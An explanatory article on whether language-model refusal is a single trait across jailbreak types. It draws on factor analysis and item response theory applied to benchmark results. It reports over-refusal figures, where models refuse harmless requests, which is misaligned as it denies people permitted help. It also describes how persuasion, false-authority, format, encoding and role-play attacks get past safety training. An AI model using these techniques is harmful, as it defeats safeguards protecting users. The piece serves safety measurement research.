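# Is refusal one skill or several? How the safety behaviour of language models holds across attack types

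## Refusal, attack types and the question

In research on language models, refusal means declining to carry out a request. Companies that make chat assistants train their models to refuse help with things like weapons and fraud, and people have tried to get round that training since it began. Some argue with the model or claim to be a doctor. Others demand the answer in a rigid format that leaves no room for a refusal, or write the request in code. Researchers call these methods jailbreaks, and they judge a model's safety largely by how often they succeed.

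Researchers disagree about whether a model that withstands one kind of jailbreak also withstands the others. Refusal may be a single skill that a model has more or less of, or it may be several largely unrelated skills grouped under one name.

In a hypothetical test, two models each face four kinds of attack. Model A gives a harmful answer to 40% of requests that come with a false claim of authority, but to only 4% each of persuasive requests, requests tied to a fixed output format and requests in code. Model B has the same figures, except that its 40% is for the format attacks and its 4% for the false claims of authority. Both average 13%. A hospital that puts model A behind a help desk, where anybody can type that they are a physician, has a much bigger problem than 13% suggests, while model B would have served it well. Whether real models differ in this way, or whether a model that often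 fails against one kind of attack tends to do badly against all of them, is an empirical question.

### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, some of which describes harmful things. As Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) point out in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, later safety training suppresses the harmful knowledge without removing it, which is why a jailbreak can still draw it out.

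Refusal training usually has two steps. In fine-tuning, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers, and adjust its weights until it responds in the same way. In preference training, they compare two answers to the same request, mark the better one and adjust the model to make answers like it more likely. People can mark the answers, or a model can mark them by checking them against written principles.

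*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) presents an open version of this recipe and reports the effect of each step. Before fine-tuning, Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, answered 21.5% of harmful requests and refused 2.7% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Fine-tuning cut the harmful answers to 4.3% but raised the needless refusals to 28.4%. Preference training then lowered the harmful answers to 2.9% and the needless refusals to 19.8%, which was still far above their original rate.

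Those needless refusals are called over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces them to harmless words that the model has come to associate with refusing. For example, "inject", "drop" and "execute" look alarming, but programmers routinely use them when discussing databases. The framing of a request can also trigger a refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters refused 17.5% of harmless requests that used the role-play or hypothetical framing typical of jailbreaks. Over-refusal matters when asking whether refusal is one skill or several, because a model that refused everything would withstand every attack without being able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

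Two things complicate the question of whether refusal is one skill or several. First, some developers no longer train models to give a flat yes or no. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* reports that GPT-5's training penalised unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewarded safe answers for being helpful, so the model can decline the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest. Second, products use separate classifiers to screen the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore gives jailbreak results for the model without those production safeguards, which are the relevant results here because the question is about the model itself.

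### Jailbreaks, judges and success rates

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack in terms of two prompts. The model would refuse the original prompt, P, so the attacker submits a modified version, P′, to try to get an on-topic answer to P. A judge, which may be a person or a program, then decides whether the response is such an answer. In *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the judge compares the response with P rather than P′, because the modification may have hidden the original intent.

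The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge scores as producing a harmful answer. If 12 of 50 attempts succeed, the ASR is 24%.

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge, the method used to decide whether an answer counts as a success. The crudest kind of judge searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts a success when it finds none. A second kind is a trained classifier that gives the answer a risk score. A third is a language model with a written rubric. It scores a refusal as zero, rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, and averages the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares all three kinds on the same eight attacks. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic had a success rate of 96.0%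 under phrase matching and 2.7% under the rubric. A closer look at one model found that 31 of 50 answers only translated the request back into English. These answers were harmless, but phrase matching counted them as successes because they contained no refusal phrase.

An attack's measured success also depends on the number of tries. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, conclude that two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable only when they estimate the same sort of quantity and both estimate it accurately. Otherwise, a model can seem weaker against one attack type than another because the testers allowed more tries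 or used a more lenient judge for that type.

### The attack types, and what they are not

Six types come up again and again.

- In a persuasion attack the user argues for the request, for instance by appealing to sympathy or describing an emergency.
- An authority pretext is a false claim of rank, profession or permission, such as posing as a security researcher.
- A format attack ties the request to a required output format or structure, so that a refusal would violate the format.
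- An encoding attack puts the request into a cipher, odd spelling or some other code that the model can still read.
- In a role-play attack the user gives the model a character to play, or a fictional setting, where its usual rules supposedly don't apply.
- Multi-turn pressure spreads the request over a conversation and moves towards the harmful part by degrees.

Other types include attacks found by automated search, and researchers classify attacks differently. Xu and colleagues sort them by mechanism into seven types, with persuasion and appeals to a persona in a single class of human-designed strategies. Anyone who expects those two to work differently will want to separate them.

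An attack type is the way a user presents a request. It can vary independently of the harm topic, which is the subject of the request, such as weapons, fraud or self-harm. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) kept the harmful goals fixed and rewrote the requests as exercises in literary or theological interpretation. Across 31 models, the attack success rate rose from 3.84% for the plain requests to between 37% and 65%, depending on the style of rewriting. Since the topics did not change, the wording must account for the increase.

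Language is harder to classify. Wei and colleagues count translation among the ways to disguise a request, while Neuwinger and colleagues treat language as a separate dimension. The second usage is more useful, if only because a person who asks in Zulu may speak Zulu and not be trying to disguise anything.

Authors use the word "format" in two senses. It can refer to a format attack, which a user carries out on a model, or to the test format, which is how an evaluator poses an item, such as multiple choice or an open question. A finding that safety scores "depend on format" could mean either.

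### Two ways for safety training to fail

The best-known explanation of jailbreaks comes from a 2023 study of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which are now old models. In it, Wei and colleagues proposed that safety training fails in two ways.

Wei and colleagues called one of these failure modes competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can create a conflict by adding an innocent-looking instruction that the model can't follow while refusing in its usual words. Once an answer has started agreeably, a pretrained model tends to continue that way, because the text it learned from seldom reverses abruptly. Wei and colleagues doubted that bigger models or more data would fix this, because the conflict comes from what the training rewards. The standard method keeps a model close to its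 pretrained state even while teaching it to be safe.

The other, mismatched generalization, occurs because pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. The main example is Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests written in it.

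If this is right, there should be at least two kinds of weakness, because the repairs differ. To fix competing objectives, a developer has to change how much weight the model gives safety when it conflicts with an instruction. To fix mismatched generalization, the developer has to add examples of the kinds of requests that safety training neglected. Either repair may leave the other weakness in place. There may be more than two kinds, because a model with a gap in ciphers need not have one in unusual output formats, and coverage failures might consist of any number of separate gaps.

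In the 2023 results, a popular role-play attack succeeded on 97% of 32 harmful prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3. A Base64 attack reversed the order, succeeding on 3%, 34% and 38% respectively. Most of that reversal is weak evidence about refusal, because GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand the encoded text and the gap between GPT-4 and Claude is a single prompt. The difference between Claude's own results on the two attacks is clearer. There were signs that Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role-play, and it refused even a harmless request presented as role-play.

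Wei and colleagues supported their account mainly by building new attacks based on its two principles. The attacks worked, and two of them mostly stopped working when the researchers changed the crucial instruction. This is decent evidence that both failures happen, but much weaker evidence that they are separate traits of models, since a laboratory that works harder on safety may well reduce both at once.

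Encoding clearly belongs under mismatched generalization. Persuasion fits competing objectives, at least if Xu and colleagues are right that human-designed strategies exploit a model's general tendency to be helpful and follow instructions. But an elaborate plea might also be unlike anything in the safety examples. Galisai and colleagues designed their rewrites to exploit both failures together.

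Authority pretexts are harder to classify. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts a similar attack, the harmful request disguised as an educational inquiry, under competing objectives. But a true claim about the user's profession can change the right answer, since a toxicologist may properly ask things that a stranger may not. A model that accepts a false claim may have balanced helpfulness and safety sensibly and only got the facts wrong, which neither of the two failures quite describes.

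Even the 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues splits format attacks between its two categories. It puts limits on style, such as a ban on long words, under competing objectives, because a professionally worded refusal would break the rule. It puts requests for unusual output formats such as JSON, a notation for structured data, under mismatched generalization. In principle, a developer could test this difference by adding refusals written in JSON to the training data. If the attack stops working, it succeeded before because the training data didn't cover refusals in that format.

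### Weaknesses that go together

To find out whether two weaknesses go together, researchers measure both in a number of models and calculate a correlation across models. Each model supplies one pair of numbers, x and y. The correlation coefficient is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models. It runs from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 when the models that do worse than average on one attack also do worse on the other, roughly in proportion, and close to 0 when one weakness is no guide to the other.

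Neuwinger and colleagues supply real numbers to try this on. They gave models harmful requests in many languages, first bare and then inside ten ready-made jailbreak disguises. These are the ASRs for five models from five developers:

| Model | Bare requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | 2.5% | 2.0% |
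| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | 2.6% | 10.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B (Allen Institute for AI) | 11.9% | 16.6% |

A correlation from a handful of models depends heavily on which models are included. Here the order is the same in both columns and r is about 0.90, which looks like one trait, but Olmo alone contributes about seven tenths of the sum in the numerator of r. The same test also covered three models from the Swiss-built Apertus family, whose pairs of figures are 12.2% and 31.8%, 6.0% and 30.9%, and 1.8% and 24.6%. With all eight models, r drops to about 0.66. The correlation also ignores levels, so adding 20 points to every figure in the right-hand column would not change r. Factor models infer unobserved traits from a whole table of such correlations, so they have the same two properties.

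The last of those Apertus models, the 8-billion-parameter version of release 1.5, shows why the answer matters for safety scores. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that in the developers' own tests, direct harmful requests succeeded 1.3% of the time and human-written jailbreaks 31.5%, for an average of 26.5%, which is a poor guide to the direct requests. If weaknesses to different attack types rise and fall together across models, a single score can still rank the models correctly for every type. If they don't, the ranking depends on which attacks the testers included. Large developers already split their results to some extent. OpenAI gives separate figures for a fixed set of jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and over-refusal, and Anthropic separates single-turn requests, over-refusal and multi-turn behaviour in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. But single figures still circulate,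 such as OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The answer also affects how developers should train models. If refusal is one skill, they can train on the attacks they already have and expect the model to become more resistant to new types too. If it is several, each type needs its own training examples, and the model will be unprepared for new types. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra partly with attacker models that it had kept out of training. The model improved on its predecessors even against multi-turn attackers that OpenAI describes as quite different from the training ones, which is some evidence that robustness carries over. However, a new attacker can still use a type of attack already used in training, and Claude v1.3 is an example of a model whose training worked against role-play attacks but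 not against encoded ones.

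## What it means for refusal to be one trait

Researchers who say that refusal "generalizes" may mean any of four things.

- The correlation claim concerns a population of models: those that resist one attack type better than average also tend to resist the others better than average.
- The shared-prompts claim concerns single prompts: those that break one model tend to break other models too.
- The mechanism claim concerns the inside of a model: one internal process produces all its refusals, whatever the attack type.
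- The transfer claim concerns training: when developers train a model against one attack type, it also gets better at resisting types that the training left out.

A buyer who picks a model by a single safety score relies on the correlation claim, while a developer who can't train against every attack type relies on the transfer claim. GPT-6 Astra improved against attacker models that OpenAI had kept out of training, which is evidence about transfer. The reversal between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 on role-play and Base64 is weak evidence about correlation.

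### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose three developers each build a model with two defences, one that refuses persuasive requests and one that refuses encoded requests. The defences share nothing, and each improves only with training examples of its own attack type. The developers have different budgets, and each splits its budget equally between the two defences.

| Developer's budget | Training examples per attack type | ASR, persuasion | ASR, encoding |
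|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | 40% | 40% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 20% | 20% |
| Large | 3,000 | 10% | 10% |

The correlation across these models is exactly 1, so the correlation claim is fully true. The mechanism claim is false, because two unconnected components produce the refusals. The transfer claim is also false. If the small developer adds 2,000 examples of persuasion, the success rate of persuasion attacks on its model falls to 10%, but the rate for encoding attacks stays at 40%. The two weaknesses are correlated only because of the developers' budgets, which are external to the models.

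Refusal rates on different attacks can also be uncorrelated across models even if each model has a single process that produces refusals. This could happen if the process starts only once the model has recognised a request as harmful. If models' ability to recognise harmful requests written in cipher is unrelated to their ability to recognise those framed as emotional appeals, their refusal rates on the two attacks will not correlate.

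The claim that models fail on the same prompts is also separate. Two models could have identical success rates because each fails on 30 of the same 100 persuasive prompts, yet have no failures in common.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations on harmful prompts about 18 topics and found that scores on the different topics largely rose and fell together. They concluded that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism, without a separate "safety circuit" for each topic. The correlations can't establish that, since differences in budget could produce the same pattern. The conclusion about mechanism has to rest on the research they cite on the inside of networks.

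### What would count as evidence

To test the correlation claim, researchers need success rates for several attack types on many models, all measured with the same judge and number of tries. The models should come from many developers, because twenty versions of one model provide much less information than twenty unrelated models.

Testing the shared-prompts claim requires giving the same prompts to different models several times each, since a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses two kinds of measure. The first is a correlation corrected for unreliability. For example, the researchers rank 91 prompt templates by how often each succeeds against a model, compare the rankings of two models, and divide the resulting correlation by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two rankings.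 A raw correlation of 0.72 between rankings with reliabilities of 0.9 becomes 0.80. The second is the flip share, the percentage of prompts that succeed in at least 90% of attempts against one model of a pair but fall short of that rate against the other. It can reveal clear disagreements between models even when the correlation is fairly high.

To test the mechanism claim, researchers have to weaken the suspected process inside a model and see whether refusals of every attack type fail together while the model's other abilities remain intact. Finding that the process is active whenever the model refuses isn't enough, because a second process might be active at the same moments.

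Testing the transfer claim requires a training experiment. In the cleanest design, researchers take two copies of one model, add examples of a single attack type to the training of one copy, and test both on the other types. They should also test both copies on harmless requests, because a copy that has only become more likely to refuse everything would otherwise look like a case of transfer.

Most of the statistical literature is about the correlation claim, and it relies on two closely related tools, factor analysis and item response theory.

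### The factor model

Factor analysis starts with a table of scores, one row per model and one column per test. Here the tests are four attack types, and a score is the share of attacks that a model resists. Researchers first standardise each column, so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The one-factor model then has the form

score = loading × factor + residual

The factor is an unobserved number for each language model. The loading is a fixed number for each test that measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. The residual is whatever remains, including luck and anything peculiar to that attack type. In the factor model, the residuals are unrelated to the factor and to one another, so two tests can correlate only through the factor.

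Suppose the four attack types are persuasion, authority pretexts, format attacks and encoding, and every loading is 0.8. A model that is one standard deviation above average on the factor should be 0.8 standard deviations above average in resisting each type. The factor accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance in each score, and the residual accounts for the other 0.36. The correlation between two scores is the product of their loadings, so every correlation in the table is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

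Now suppose there are two factors. Refusal under persuasion and authority pretexts depends on one, perhaps the ability to withstand an argument, and refusal under format attacks and encoding depends on the other, perhaps the ability to recognise harm in an unusual form. The loadings are still 0.8, so the correlation within each pair is still 0.64. The correlation between attacks from different pairs also depends on how strongly the two factors correlate. If the factors correlate at 0.5, persuasion and encoding correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the factors are uncorrelated, attacks from different pairs are uncorrelated too.

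The pattern is easy to see in the table with four tests, but with hundreds, researchers summarise it by its eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest variance across the models that a weighted sum of the scores can have when the squares of the weights add up to 1. Each later eigenvalue is the greatest variance of such a sum that is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. Four standardised scores have a total variance of 4, so their eigenvalues add up to 4.

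In the one-factor case, the best weights are equal, ½ for each test. The weighted sum has a variance of 1 + 3 × 0.64 = 2.92, or 73% of the total. Any contrast between tests, such as persuasion minus encoding, has a variance of only 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. With two factors correlated at 0.5, the equally weighted sum has a variance of 1 + 0.64 + 2 × 0.32 = 2.28, and the contrast between the two pairs has a variance of 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.32 = 1.00. This contrast separates models that are better at withstanding argument from those that are better at handling unusual forms.

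| | One factor | Two factors, correlated at 0.5 | Two uncorrelated factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a pair | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Correlation between pairs | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Eigenvalues | 2.92, 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 | 2.28, 1.00, 0.36, 0.36 | 1.64, 1.64, 0.36, 0.36 |
| Largest eigenvalue ÷ next largest | 8.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

### One general factor and several smaller ones

The middle column is probably the most realistic. It has two factors, but a model that is strong on one is usually fairly strong on the other, so neither "one trait" nor "several traits" describes it very well.

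*The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* describes an alternative, the bifactor model, in which every score depends on a general factor and on one group factor that it shares with only some of the other scores. The group factors are uncorrelated with the general factor and, in the simplest version, with each other.

A description of this kind reproduces the correlations in the middle column exactly. Every attack type has a loading of 0.57 on a general factor and another of 0.57 on the group factor for its pair. The square of each loading is about 0.32. Two attack types in different pairs share only the general factor, so they correlate at 0.32. Two in the same pair share both factors, so they correlate at 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64.

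Using the same data, one researcher could therefore report two correlated refusal skills, and another could report general refusal plus two specialities. Neither description fits the data better, and under both, a single score misses half of the variance that the factors explain. Asking whether refusal is one trait is less useful than asking how much of the variation between models the general factor covers, and how much remains for particular attack types.

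### Choosing the number of factors

Real correlations are never as neat as those in the example, so researchers have to decide how many factors to keep. They have several criteria for this, which can lead to different numbers of factors.

The simplest is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the next. Zhang and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a ratio above 3 justifies treating the scores as one-dimensional, and theirs was 7.37. In the four-attack example the rule gives the right answer in all three columns. But the ratio rises with the correlation between the factors. If the two factors correlated at 0.65 and nothing else changed, the ratio would pass 3, although there would still be two factors. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) estimated a correlation of 0.785 between resistance to direct requests and resistance to requests inside a longer scenario.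 At that correlation, the ratio would be about 4.2.

The same thing happens with questionnaires for people. *The preliminary measurement properties of the person-centred community care inventory (PERCCI)* reports a ratio of 8.6 for a questionnaire whose 18 items also formed three usable subscales. A high ratio is good evidence of a strong general factor, but there may still be other factors.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, checks whether a factor is larger than chance alone would produce. Even unrelated scores correlate a little in a limited set of models, which pushes the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix above 1. The researcher therefore generates many random datasets of the same size and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the random eigenvalues at the same rank.

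This form of parallel analysis can miss factors that correlate with each other. In the middle column, the second eigenvalue is 1.00, slightly below the average second eigenvalue for four unrelated scores, so parallel analysis would usually keep one factor when there are two. Another version removes the residual variance from each score before calculating the eigenvalues. That subtracts 0.36 from each eigenvalue, leaving 1.92, 0.64, 0 and 0, while the eigenvalues for unrelated scores drop to near zero. With a decent number of models, this version would keep both factors. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied both versions to eight safety benchmarks and found two factors with the first and three with the second.

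Two other criteria measure how well a model with a given number of factors reproduces the observed correlations. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, adjusted for the number of parameters in the model. By convention, a value below 0.06 means a close fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much the model improves on a baseline in which all the scores are unrelated, and the usual threshold is 0.95. A one-factor model fitted to the middle column would have an RMSEA of about 0.43 and a CFI of about 0.70, so it would clearly fail both criteria. With few scores, however, the RMSEA may never reach the threshold. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the RMSEA for their eight scores kept improving as they added factors but never indicated a close fit.

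The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets fit against complexity:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the fitted model. A lower BIC is better. An extra factor always raises L, so the k ln n term penalises the parameters it adds. Researchers can also test directly whether an extra factor improves prediction by hiding some of the data. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers, fitted models with different numbers of traits to the rest, and compared how well each model predicted the hidden answers.

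Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got their lowest BIC with two traits, but three fit better by CFI. Their firm conclusion was that there are at least two, which seems right. The exact number of factors is often the least certain result of a factor analysis, and a report of "three factors" means little without the criterion used to choose that number and the correlations between the factors.

### Item response theory

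A success rate treats all prompts alike. If model A resists 80 easy attacks out of 100 and model B resists 80 hard ones, they get the same score. Item response theory (IRT) analyses individual answers instead. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes IRT models as latent factor models for categorical data, such as pass or fail, so IRT is closely related to the method above.

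The two-parameter model gives the probability that a model resists a prompt as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The model's trait, θ, is its resistance. The prompt has a difficulty, b, which is the level of resistance at which a model has an even chance of refusing. It also has a discrimination, a, which determines how sharply the chance of refusal changes with resistance near b.

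If a prompt has difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 2, models with θ = 0, 1 and 2 resist it 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. If a were only 0.5, the same models would resist it 38%, 50% and 62% of the time, so a response to that prompt would tell us much less about which model was stronger. The Rasch model, a simpler version, gives every prompt the same discrimination. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, reject it for safety tests because prompts differ so much in how sharply they separate models.

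In the formula, the shared-prompts claim is about b, the difficulty of a prompt. A one-trait model uses the same b for every language model, so it assumes that broadly the same prompts are hard for all of them. The correlation claim is about whether a single value of θ for each language model is enough for every attack type.

If one value won't do, researchers can give each model several traits:

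P = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁) + a₂(θ₂ − b₂) + …)

In the two-factor example, θ₁ would be resistance to argument and θ₂ resistance to unusual forms. A persuasive prompt would have a large a₁ and an a₂ of zero, and an encoded prompt would have the reverse. *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing from the Stanford AIMS Lab, likewise treats different kinds of prompt change, such as a new format or gradual escalation over several turns, as different dimensions of attack.

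Researchers can estimate every discrimination from the data, or they can decide in advance which prompts measure which trait. Estimating them all can reveal a grouping that nobody expected, but the resulting traits are hard to interpret because different sets of traits can fit the data equally well. Deciding in advance lets researchers test a specific hypothesis, such as that persuasion and format attacks depend on different traits.

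The formula with several traits adds its terms together, so when a jailbreak combines two methods, great strength in θ₁ can make up for weakness in θ₂. This is reasonable if the model weighs all the signs of harm in a request together, but wrong if the attack needs to get past only one of two defences, because then the weaker trait should decide the outcome.

Both versions also assume that once a model's traits are fixed, its answers to different prompts are independent. Fifty prompts built from a single jailbreak template may break this assumption, since a template that works on a model once will probably work again. The effect of the shared wording can then look like an additional trait.

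### A factor describes differences between models

A refusal factor summarises how models differ from one another, so a study of a single model could never find one. It is like the size factor that a factor analysis of people's limb measurements would produce. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but stretching an arm doesn't lengthen a leg. Similarly, finding a refusal factor doesn't show that a model has a single refusal mechanism, or that training it to resist one type of attack would help it resist others.

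Factor analysis may therefore fail to detect a process common to all models. If all the models tested were equally resistant to each attack type, there would be no variance to analyse and so no factor, even if the same mechanism produced every refusal in all of them. Conversely, the three developers with different budgets would produce a perfect factor without any common mechanism.

A factor also depends on which models the researchers include, just as the correlation between bare and disguised requests fell when three Apertus models were added to the other five. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* makes the same point about tests of whether one dimension is enough. A failure applies to those prompts with those models, and other models or a narrower set of prompts might pass.

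The correlations also cannot identify what produces a factor. Truong and Koyejo note in *AI Measurement Science* that different structures can imply the same responses. The scores might have a shared cause, or they might influence one another directly without a shared one, and the data can be very hard to use to distinguish these cases. Researchers' names for factors are also interpretations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe theirs as summaries of which scores go together, which further research would have to validate.

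Even with a perfect one-factor result, a model that is resistant overall could still be weak against particular attack types. In the example with four loadings of 0.8, suppose a model is one standard deviation more resistant than average on the factor. If the residuals are normally distributed, it has about a 9% chance of being worse than average against any given attack type, and about a 32% chance of being worse than average against at least one of the four.

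## Refusal across harm topics and languages

The strongest correlational evidence that refusal is one trait comes from Zhang and colleagues. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful questions in English and nine other languages, including Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. The questions cover 18 categories of harm, including theft, weapons, fraud and self-harm. They put each question to 61 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek ten times in each language, which produced about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer was safe. On a sample of answers, its verdicts matched one human evaluator's 93% of the time and another's 97% of the time.

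The questions vary in topic and language but not in attack type. Most are plain requests, with no false credentials, required format or cipher, so finding a single factor in these data would not show whether a model that resists persuasion also resists ciphers.

### One factor across 18 topics

Zhang and colleagues scored each configuration on each of 18 categories and correlated the scores. The usual check that scores overlap enough to make a factor analysis worthwhile is the Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin (KMO) measure. It compares the ordinary correlations with those that remain between two scores after adjusting for all the others. The KMO runs from 0 to 1, and here it was 0.942, which is very high. However, a high KMO doesn't imply a single factor. If nine categories depended on one trait and the other nine on an unrelated trait, all with loadings of 0.8, the KMO would be about 0.97.

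The eigenvalue ratio of 7.37 is better evidence, since it is far above the rule-of-thumb threshold of 3. But it compares the first factor only with the second. With 18 scores, the first factor could cover anywhere from 30% of the variance, if the other 17 factors share the rest equally, to 88%, if the second factor accounts for all the rest. The correlations between categories were generally high, so the true figure is probably well above 30%.

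Zhang and colleagues also tested whether questions on the same topic share anything beyond the general trait. They used Yen's Q3, which correlates the differences between actual answers and the one-trait model's predictions for pairs of questions. If language models had a separate skill for weapons, one that did better than predicted on one weapons question would tend to do so on the others. The average Q3 was 0.027 within categories and 0.004 between them, both far below the usual warning level of 0.2.

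This is good evidence against large topic-specific skills, though the effects of small ones can add up across questions. In a category of 18 questions, a Q3 of 0.027 would mean that about a third of the unexplained variance in the category's average score is shared between questions rather than noise. An average over all categories could also hide one unusual category.

The result was weaker on XSafety, a second set of prompts, with a ratio of 3.31 that Zhang and colleagues call borderline. The choice of prompts therefore affects how dominant the general factor looks.

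### Sixteen base models

The 61 configurations are variants of only 16 base models, each run at up to four settings that control how randomly it chooses words. Variants of the same model barely differ, and about 99.7% of the variation in estimated robustness was between base models. Counting near-copies separately doesn't bias a correlation much, because duplicating every row of a table leaves r unchanged, but it makes the correlation look more precise than it is.

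Zhang and colleagues repeated their item response analysis with one configuration per base model. The robustness rankings hardly changed (rank correlation 0.993), and the share of models most vulnerable in English was similar, at 6 of 16 compared with 22 of 61 in the original analysis. These checks support the robustness estimates but didn't include the factor analysis. The KMO could not be calculated from 16 models because it requires more models than categories. The finding of one factor across topics may well be right, but it is based on 16 base models from five developers.

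In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) provide a partly independent test with 13 open models and five safety benchmarks. If each topic had its own trait, fraud scores from two benchmarks, for example, should correlate more strongly than fraud and malware scores from one benchmark. The same-topic correlation was higher for only four of the ten topics they compared, by less than 0.03 each time. Within a benchmark, a topic's average correlation with the other topics was between 0.66 and 0.84.

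That favours a general trait, but three of the 13 models were versions with the refusal behaviour removed. Such models do badly on almost every topic, which raises all the correlations. The correlation between benchmarks was also only 0.29 to 0.39 for privacy, political campaigning and hate, so benchmarks that use the same topic label may be measuring quite different things.

### Wide gaps between topics

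Some models are much easier to attack on one topic than on another. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested ten models with an automated attack that pursues several conversations at once and changes tactics when the model resists. The attack succeeded against MiniMax M2 on 10% of violent requests and 70% of privacy requests. Young suggests that such models may have had safety training for particular categories.

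The evidence for this gap is thin. Each of the two topics had only ten requests, with one success in one topic and seven in the other. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time, but Young picked this example from a table of ten models and five topics.

Even a real gap of 60 points would be compatible with a single trait. In item response theory, prompts differ in difficulty, and privacy requests may simply be harder for every model to refuse. Suppose all prompts have a discrimination of 1, violent requests have a difficulty of −2.2 and privacy requests have a difficulty of 0.85. Three models that differ only in their general resistance, θ, would then have these attack success rates:

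| Resistance (θ) | Violence | Privacy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 24% | 22 points |
| 0 | 10% | 70% | 60 points |
| −4 | 86% | 99% | 13 points |

The gap is widest for the middle model because the others are close to 0% or 100% on at least one topic. Young's results look similar, since the most vulnerable models failed almost everywhere and only the more resistant ones had visible gaps. Factor analysis does not account for such differences in difficulty.

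A single trait has more trouble with crossovers, where each of two models is better on a different topic. The chance of resisting any prompt rises with θ, so apart from luck, the model with the higher θ should do at least as well on every topic. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to 12 models, four of which they also ran in a reasoning mode. These are some of the refusal rates:

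| Model | Violent crimes | Indiscriminate weapons | Defamation | Specialised advice | All 14 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 42% | 20% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 92% | 60% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 75% | 17% | 40% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 83% | 70% | 92% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 57% | 42% | 30% | 64% |

Much of the table is consistent with refusal being a single trait, with some topics harder than others. Every model refused at least 85% of the requests about violent crime and at most 80% of those for specialised advice. But GPT-4o refused more requests about weapons than Claude Opus 4.6 did, and far fewer about defamation. Across the 12 models in their standard mode, refusal rates for hate and sexual content correlate at about 0.78, while the correlation between weapons and defamation is about zero.

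The weapons figures are the least reliable. Some topics had only about ten prompts, and Li and colleagues left out requests that a filter outside the model had blocked. If the filter blocked the worst weapons requests, Claude's 50% figure applies only to the milder ones.

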